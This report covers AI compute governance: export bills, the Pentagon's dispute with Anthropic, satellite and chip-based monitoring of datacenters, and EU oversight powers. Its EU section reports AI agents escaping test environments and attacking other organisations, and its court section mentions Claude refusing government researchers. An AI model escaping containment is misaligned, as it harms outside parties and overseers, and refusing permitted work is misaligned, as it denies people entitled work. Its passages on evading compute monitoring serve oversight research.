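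The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department require a licence when a foreign person uses a US-controlled item remotely over a network, if the Commerce Secretary finds that the use could seriously threaten US security or foreign policy. Companies that broke the rules could face the same kinds of penalties as illegal exporters. The Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026) contains the bill and the House debate.

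The bill wouldn't ban anything until the department wrote regulations, which it could make narrow or broad. One supporter told the House that the bill was about users from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. But the definition covers any "foreign person", so in principle the department could also restrict a company in Paris or Abu Dhabi.

The bill would be hard to enforce abroad. The US couldn't easily inspect an Indonesian datacenter, and Indonesia might consider the rental legal. The US's main threat would be to cut off the operator's supply of American chips. That could work well against a company planning to expand, but less well against one that already had all the chips it needed. The bill also wouldn't cover Chinese chips in Chinese datacenters.

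The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, but it still needs the Senate's approval and the president's signature. It had not become law by 26 June, when two House members introduced a separate bill and still called renting a loophole. *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026) describes that second bill, which would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. The Remote Access Security Act doesn't appear to have become law since. If it hasn't when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

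### US demands for data stored in Europe

The operator's nationality matters for data as well as chips. In 2013 US investigators demanded a customer's emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin. Microsoft refused, arguing that a US warrant didn't apply in Ireland, and an appeals court agreed in 2016. Congress changed the law in 2018 with the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data (CLOUD) Act. A cloud provider under US jurisdiction now has to hand over data it controls in response to a valid demand, wherever the data is stored.

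To get the contents of a customer's files from a European datacenter, US investigators generally need a judge to approve a warrant based on evidence of a crime. The provider can object if the demand conflicts with another country's law. European privacy law restricts handing personal data to foreign authorities, so a provider can still face contradictory orders from two governments.

Cloud companies have responded with "sovereign clouds", which limit foreign access and control. Amazon opened one in Brandenburg, Germany, in January 2026. It is separate from Amazon's other regions, its staff live in the EU, and Amazon designed it to keep working without a connection to the rest of the world. But Amazon still owns it, so a US court could decide that Amazon controls the data.

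S3NS, a French company controlled by the defence firm Thales, runs Google's cloud software in France, where the strictest government certification limits how much of a provider non-European companies can own. US investigators would find it much harder to get data from S3NS through Google. S3NS still relies on Google for software updates.

| Type of cloud | US demand for data | US order to stop service | End of American software updates and chips |
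|---|---|---|---|
| American company's ordinary European region | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed |
| American-owned sovereign cloud | Probably exposed | Could keep running for a while, but its owner must obey US law | Exposed over time |
| European-owned cloud with American technology | Mostly protected | Mostly protected at first | Exposed over time |
| European-owned cloud with its own software | Mostly protected | Mostly protected | Still needs chips |

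Encryption helps if the customer keeps the key, because the provider can then hand over only encrypted files. That works well for backups, but an AI model has to process readable data, so the customer would also need confidential computing.

Europeans also worry about losing services altogether. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost access to his Microsoft email after the US imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had not stopped serving the court itself.

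A sovereign cloud can't guarantee access to an American model. When Anthropic disabled Fable 5 for everyone in June 2026, a European bank would have lost it even if all its data was stored in Germany or France. A bank running a downloaded open-weight model on its own servers would have been much safer from the kind of order that led to the shutdown, though it would still have needed new chips eventually.

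### The Pentagon's threat to Anthropic's hosts

The US government can also pressure cloud companies as a customer. In late 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow all lawful uses of its model Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its limits but refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. About an hour later, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth wrote on X that he was having Anthropic designated a supply-chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

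Taken literally, this would have made Amazon, Google and Microsoft choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon, because all three host Anthropic's models and do defence work. *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) notes that Amazon and Google are also two of Anthropic's biggest investors. Anthropic could have lost access to most of its chips without anyone ordering a datacenter to close.

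Anthropic's dependence on defence contractors has since grown. In May, SpaceX, which also works for the Pentagon, began leasing Colossus 1 to Anthropic. According to Anthropic's October figures, these four hosts account for up to $372.5 billion of its computing commitments, or roughly four-fifths of the total of about $458.5 billion.

The formal letter that Anthropic received on 4 March was much narrower than Hegseth's post. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it applied only when customers used Claude as a direct part of military contracts. *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) reported that Microsoft's lawyers concluded the company could keep working with Anthropic on projects unrelated to defence. The defence manufacturer Lockheed Martin, however, said it would look for other suppliers of language models.

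Microsoft was right about the ban on all business. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the government had conceded the ban had no legal basis. But the judge also saw how the Pentagon could enforce it without a law, by quietly giving no new contracts to companies that kept working with Anthropic. A cloud company might never be able to prove why it had lost a contract.

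### Two designations and two rulings

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the courts reached opposite results.

| | Section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |
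| Effect now | A permanent injunction blocks it | The Pentagon can exclude Claude from its contracts |
| Next step | Government expected to appeal | Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case |

The California judge found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing it for public criticism. She also found no good reason to think Anthropic would sabotage its models. Once Claude is running on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic can't see requests, change the model or shut it down. The Pentagon had continued contract talks after the designation, and one official wrote on 4 March that the two sides were "very close".

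The appeals court accepted that Anthropic couldn't change a model already in use, but thought its control over training was enough. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one government agency. Those judges thought it reasonable to fear that a refusal during a military operation could lead to deaths. They decided that the second law doesn't require intent to cause harm, but the dissenting judge disagreed.

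Claude's refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention are fairly weak evidence about the military's version of the model. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial version and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. Still, any model might refuse an order at a bad moment, and the Pentagon can choose another supplier for that reason without calling Anthropic a security risk.

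The remaining designation mainly affects cloud companies' military work. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that contractors must remove Anthropic's products only when a Pentagon contracting officer tells them to in writing. Amazon might therefore have to stop using Claude on a defence contract, but it should still be able to rent chips to Anthropic for other customers. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns that some uses will be harder to classify, such as administrative work that supports both military and civilian contracts.

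The law firm also warns that if the ability to interfere with a service is enough to label a company a supply-chain risk, the Pentagon might apply that label to a cloud provider that threatened to suspend an account over unpaid bills. Every host has that ability, so a broad reading of the ruling would let the government choose which hosts to punish.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Full rehearings are rare, but Morse (2026) argues in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that this one is likely, because since 2018 the court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive branch. The court has not announced a decision.

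### Whose law applies in orbit

In January 2026 SpaceX asked US regulators for permission to launch up to a million satellites that would work as datacenters. Under the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, the country that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction over it. The countries it passes over don't gain the jurisdiction they would have over a building on their land. The treaty also requires countries to authorise and supervise their own companies' activities in space.

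The US would therefore have power over a US-registered satellite run by SpaceX, even when it was above China. Other governments could still regulate users on their territory and refuse permission for the ground stations and radio links that connect those users to the satellite. But local police couldn't enter the satellite, and staff couldn't go there to disconnect its power.

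## Overseeing AI through the buildings that house it

A government can use its power over a site only if it knows the site exists and has some idea of what its chips are doing. Hardware is a natural place to start because the other ingredients of AI (code, training data and model weights) are files that are easy to copy. A chip can be in only one place at a time, and its owner can keep others from using it.

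Belfield (2024) writes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that training frontier AI requires huge, expensive sites that are hard to hide, and that only five to ten companies can afford it. Very few firms make the chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. By comparison, each dual-use good under nuclear export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide.

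A government could therefore let companies buy large numbers of chips only if they accept oversight. Belfield acknowledges that the case would be much weaker if algorithms became far more efficient, or if companies could train frontier models across many scattered sites.

### Finding the sites

Epoch AI identifies datacenters in satellite images by looking for three features: cooling equipment on the roof or beside the building, rows of backup generators, and a substation. A warehouse or factory may have one of these but rarely has all three. Most leads come from company announcements, news reports, social media and other databases, but some come by chance. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus campus, Epoch found new Amazon and Microsoft sites nearby.

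They then estimate the site's power from its cooling, since almost all the electricity that enters a datacenter becomes heat. Using the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, Epoch built a model that predicts a unit's capacity from its type, its size and its fans:

- IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead accounts for heat from other equipment, such as power supplies and lights. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, images show seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gives them a capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit lists the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 MW.

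Air-quality permits help in estimating a datacenter's power because they list its diesel generators, which often have enough capacity for the whole site. But some sites have less, and at Fairwater Atlanta the GPUs have no generators. Epoch therefore compares several sources where it can. For Abilene, it had six estimates of total power per building, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, and chose 147 MW.

The biggest mistakes come from misidentifying the equipment. Epoch first mistook the coolers at Fairwater Wisconsin for evaporative towers and estimated 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings are a different problem because they can hold tens of thousands of chips with no obvious fans outside.

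Where Epoch had another figure for comparison, the model's estimate was between 77% and 118% of it. This range overstates the model's accuracy, because Epoch had adjusted the model using some of the same figures. Epoch itself gives a wider margin of error, saying that about 80% of its power estimates are correct to within a factor of 1.4, so about 20 of the 99 sites on the list are probably further off than that.

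In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the 86 sites on its list covered 44% of the world's AI computing capacity. Adding 13 more sites raised that share only to 46%, although the world total was also growing. Much of the remaining capacity may be at sites below 100 MW, which attract less attention.

### Huawei's campus at Horinger

Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia is a good test of the method outside the US. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) describes three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. The northern zone has too few cooling towers for powerful AI chips. Four buildings in the other two zones have many more, enough for 286 MW of IT power. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that Epoch checked the 286 MW figure against the substation (304 MW) and the backup generators (230 MW).

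The images also show which buildings are running. In one, water vapour hangs over a cooling tower. In another, spinning fans leave coloured "ghosts" because the satellite records each colour at a slightly different moment. By August 2026, three of the four buildings showed signs of running.

The cooling shows how much power a building could use, but not how many racks are inside. Epoch AI reduced its figures to 170 MW for the three buildings because only about 76% of the racks in the area were reportedly in use.

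Estimating the number of chips from power is harder still. Epoch inferred the chip types from Huawei's sales and estimated about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones. Together they are equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. Cottier and Bye put this at 7% of Colossus 2's capacity, though it is about 5.5% of the latest estimate for that site.

Even the top of the range is less than a tenth of Colossus 2, so the comparison between the two sites holds despite the uncertainty. But if a treaty limited each site to 100,000 H100-equivalents, nobody could tell from these images whether Huawei was complying.

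### What satellites would miss

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find sites above about 10 MW. In the test they rely on, software that classified satellite images found every datacenter above that size and missed all four below it. A 1 MW site can use the same sort of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and a 100 kW site fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

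Electricity records have a similar limit. Datacenters and cryptocurrency mines both have high, steady demand all day, and the US has at least 137 large mines. A datacenter that draws 100 kW is one of millions of medium-sized commercial customers.

Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10 MW with 10,000 H100s. Newer chips do much more computing for the same heat, so a site just small enough to escape notice could be far more powerful than that:

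- 10,000 kW ÷ 227 kW per Vera Rubin rack ≈ 44 racks
- 44 racks × 640 H100-equivalents ≈ 28,000 H100-equivalents

Running at 40% of their top speed, those chips could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about nine months. If better algorithms cut the computation needed to a tenth, the run would take less than a month.

A government could hide a site better, for example by putting it inside a factory that already uses a lot of power. Koopmanschap and Barten think hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents can't be ruled out. The top of that range is the size of Colossus 1 when it held the world record in September 2024. They also note that the owners of about a million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced may be impossible to trace.

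### Counting the chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) therefore proposes putting more effort into tracking chips than into searching for secret buildings. Tracking would start at the few factories that make the chips. Each chip would get a serial number, and a registry would record every sale and move until the chip reached a known datacenter.

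Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. Suppose the registry lists 100,000 chips at a site, but the owner has secretly removed 1,000 of them. If inspectors pick 300 serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips, they have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). Cameras at the doors could record removals between visits.

A registry started now would cover new chips well but miss those that have already disappeared. The missing chips become less important as they age, unless the computing needed to do something dangerous falls even faster.

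People can also report missing chips. In May 2026 the US Senate passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would reward whistleblowers who report smuggling, according to Senator Warner's office (2026). The House had yet to vote on it.

### Checking a location by signal delay

A chip could also help prove where it is. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a method using "landmark" servers at known locations. A server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with its secret key, and the server measures how long the reply takes to arrive. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby.

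Suppose a chip should be in Kuala Lumpur, and a server about 300 km away in Singapore gets its reply after 10 milliseconds. The signal took at most 5 milliseconds each way:

- In ordinary fibre: 5 milliseconds × 200 km per millisecond = 1,000 km at most
- At the speed of light in a vacuum: 5 milliseconds × 300 km per millisecond = 1,500 km at most

Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a chip smuggled there would need at least 17 milliseconds to reply to a server in Singapore. A much faster reply shows that the chip isn't in mainland China, though it doesn't show that the chip is in Kuala Lumpur. Cables don't run in straight lines, so a chip that really is in Kuala Lumpur might need 6 milliseconds to reply rather than the ideal 3. If the server were much further away, that chip's reply could be too slow to rule out mainland China.

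Proxies and artificial delays can't make a distant chip look close, because they only slow its reply. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports that critics worry smugglers could use them to fool the location check. Stealing the chip's secret key would fool the check, because a computer in Singapore could then answer for a chip in Shenzhen. Scher and Thiergart consider key theft the main security problem.

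Other criticisms are stronger. A chip on an isolated network can't reply, and the SL5 draft requires that isolation for the most valuable models. The check also doesn't reveal who is using the chip, so the 2,304 Nvidia chips that INF Tech rented in Indonesia would have passed every time.

Cost is a weak objection. CSIS cites estimates of less than $1 million for the software update and $2.5–12.5 million a year for 100 to 500 landmark servers, which is very little for a company of Nvidia's size.

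### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would direct the US Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. As introduced in May 2025, the bill gave the industry 180 days to start checking chips' locations and required the government to study stronger features, such as protection against tampering. A House committee approved a version 42–0 in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025).

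The bill is now close to becoming law. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December 2026 the last lawmaker whose approval it needed agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill. Congress still has to pass the defence bill, as it has every year for the past half century, and the president has to sign it.

On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds outside the US to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track where its chips are for US government audits. An industry group that includes Nvidia had argued that tracking was untested and might be impossible, which is now harder to believe.

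Nvidia has also objected to "kill switches" in its chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* supports the bill and quotes a clause saying that it doesn't require them. The Commerce Department could learn that a chip had moved, but would still need investigators, courts or a foreign government to get the chip back.

### Learning what the chips are doing

Knowing where a chip is doesn't reveal whether it is training a frontier model or answering customers' questions. Each way of finding out has a different blind spot:

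| Method | What it reveals | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors on site | The number and type of chips, how they are connected, whether they are running | What the programs calculate, unless inspectors can read the code |
| The host's records | Chips rented, hours used, power and traffic volumes | The purpose of a job, and anything the tenant runs with other hosts |
| Network monitoring | Whether groups of chips exchange as much data as a large training run needs | Work inside each group, and the contents of encrypted traffic |
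| Attestation | Which software a chip has loaded | Flaws in that software, and chips that don't take part |
| Repeating a sample of jobs | Whether the lab described those jobs truthfully | Jobs that the lab didn't declare |

Training makes power demand rise and fall across the whole site, so monitoring power use may be a cheap way to detect it. But Scher and Thiergart doubt that this would work against a government determined to cheat. Microsoft already smooths its power use at Atlanta for the sake of the grid, and such a government could use the same methods to disguise a training run.

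A stronger approach is to account for all the time the chips have been running. The lab declares every job, and inspectors check as many as they can, partly by running samples again. They then work out what the lab could have done in the unexplained time. Suppose a site has 10,000 H100s and inspectors can account for 95% of a year:

- Unexplained time: 10,000 chips × 8,760 hours × 5% ≈ 4.4 million chip-hours
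- Most computing possible in that time: about 3 × 10²⁵ operations

The inspectors could rule out a secret run of 10²⁶ operations, a common threshold in proposals for regulation, but not one of 10²⁵. Ten such sites would together have enough unexplained computing time for 3 × 10²⁶ operations, so a lab that could combine its sites could hide a run above the threshold.

The most practical way Scher and Thiergart propose to prevent that is to limit the connections between groups of chips. They suggest groups of 128 chips, with fast links within each group and a very slow link to the outside. A link of 1 megabyte per second is fast enough to send written answers, but would take 23 days to send one full update for a model with a trillion weights.

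Training methods that communicate less would weaken the limit. For a model with 12 billion weights, the largest size in Google's tests of such a method, the update would take less than seven hours. A single group could also train a model by itself. At top speed, its 128 H100s would need about 12 years for 10²⁶ operations but only six or seven weeks for 10²⁴, the point at which the strictest proposal that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed would ban training. That proposal would also monitor any cluster with at least 16 H100s, the number in two ordinary servers.

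### Checking without exposing secrets

Labs have good reasons to keep inspectors away from their code. A rival could learn valuable methods from it, and every extra person with access makes theft easier. Two governments could check each other's computing jobs by rerunning them in a datacenter that both trusted, but Scher and Thiergart call that "a tall order".

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting each AI chip in a sealed case with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out. This "guarantee processor" could certify that a model took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train without revealing the exact number or any code. If someone opened the case, the device would erase its secret keys and could permanently disable the AI chip. The design would be public so that rival governments could check it for hidden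 functions.

Nobody should expect this soon. In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart judged that most of the methods they studied needed years of research. These were the main exceptions:

- Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately, if governments let them in.
- Whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff are likely to work and have been used in other treaties.
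- Limits on connections between chips would need only minor changes to existing technology.

They also thought engineers could design and test one version of the sealed device in under two years, then add it to existing chips. In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten still described the technical solutions as unfinished.

Koopmanschap and Barten are nevertheless fairly optimistic about known sites. If inspectors can't tell what the chips are doing, they can have the power cut and check that it stays off. The two researchers expect hidden sites to be the hardest part of any agreement, yet the eight proposals they compared focused more on monitoring known ones. Their analysis covers only what is technically possible, not how the US and China would check each other's inspections or what either would do about a violation.

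### Duties on cloud companies

Domestic rules can start with companies that already keep records. Belfield describes US requirements to report large datacenters, frontier training runs and large cloud jobs for foreign customers. These requirements came from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Belfield wanted to add regular, anonymised reports on how the largest datacenters were used, and eventually inspections.

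A lab can split its work between hosts, as Anthropic does with at least six. Each host might see a job too small to report. For the rule to work, the reports would have to go to one regulator that could add them up, and hosts would have to identify the customer behind each account.

CSIS argues that cloud companies should check their customers as banks do. This could matter more than tracking where chips are, which can help only with smuggled ones. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that China gets nearly a quarter of its AI computing by using chips remotely and another fifth from smuggled chips, according to the Hindustan Times article *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*.

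US export rules have begun to cover some of this remote use. Since 19 November 2026, a datacenter operator can need a licence if it starts using its existing advanced chips to supply "significant computing power" to a company headquartered in China, according to Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. The operator in Indonesia reportedly knew who its customer was, so a name check would have been enough there. A customer that rents through a middleman in Japan or Kazakhstan would be harder to spot, because the operator would need to know who owns the middleman and who logs in.

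### The EU's powers since August 2026

The EU regulates the company that offers a model, wherever its datacenters are. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and its developer has to notify the European Commission. A thousand H100s running at top speed could do that much computing in about two months, so a regulator couldn't rely on satellites to find developers who don't notify the Commission.

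Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate AI models and order companies to reduce risks. A Commission regulation lets it appoint independent experts and request access to a model's source code. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU and fine a company just for refusing an information request, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). The €15 million figure is the higher one only for companies with a turnover below €500 million.

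The first big test involves OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents escaped from test environments and attacked other organisations. By 4 December the Commission had sent the two companies only requests for information. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings in December or January.

The Act exempts some research, and *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about how far the law reaches. If the exemption covers a lab's internal tests, the Commission could have little power over a model until the lab prepares to release it. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the escapes could still count as a failure to assess risks.

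### Evaluators inside the labs

Records from a datacenter can show that a lab has finished a very large training run, but someone has to test the resulting model to find out whether it can help someone build a weapon or ignores instructions. Belfield proposes independent tests during training and, eventually, a regulator that could refuse permission to release a model.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei went further and called for a US law that would place evaluators inside the leading labs. These evaluators could see models the lab uses only internally and ask staff about odd results. A lab could still hide a model from them or give them a weaker version. Comparing the lab's list of training runs with bills from the companies that host its computing would help reveal any run missing from the list.

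Such evaluators would know a lot about the lab's methods, so they would need the same vetting as its staff. They would also need to work for someone other than the lab, or they might hesitate to report bad news.

### Who holds the controls

Rules enforced through hardware give a lot of power to whoever sets them. Under Petrie and colleagues' design, a chip could stop working unless it received an approved update about every three months. Control over those updates could belong to the chip's owner, a single government, or a group of governments that had to agree.

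A single government might use that power against its critics or its trading partners. A California judge has found that the US government punished Anthropic for public criticism. Anthropic could challenge the punishment in court, but if its chips had needed government updates to keep running, they might have stopped working before the court ruled.

Foreign buyers also worry about controls built into chips. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over claims that its H20 chips could be tracked or turned off remotely, which Nvidia denied. CSIS warns that such controls could drive even friendly countries to other suppliers. If enough of them switched, the US would lose much of the influence that makes hardware useful for oversight.

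Requiring several governments to agree would make abuse harder. But if stopping a training run required unanimous consent, the country doing the training could veto the decision. If continuing one required unanimous consent, any country could shut down the others' AI industries. A majority vote would avoid both problems, though the US and China would each have to accept that other countries could outvote it.
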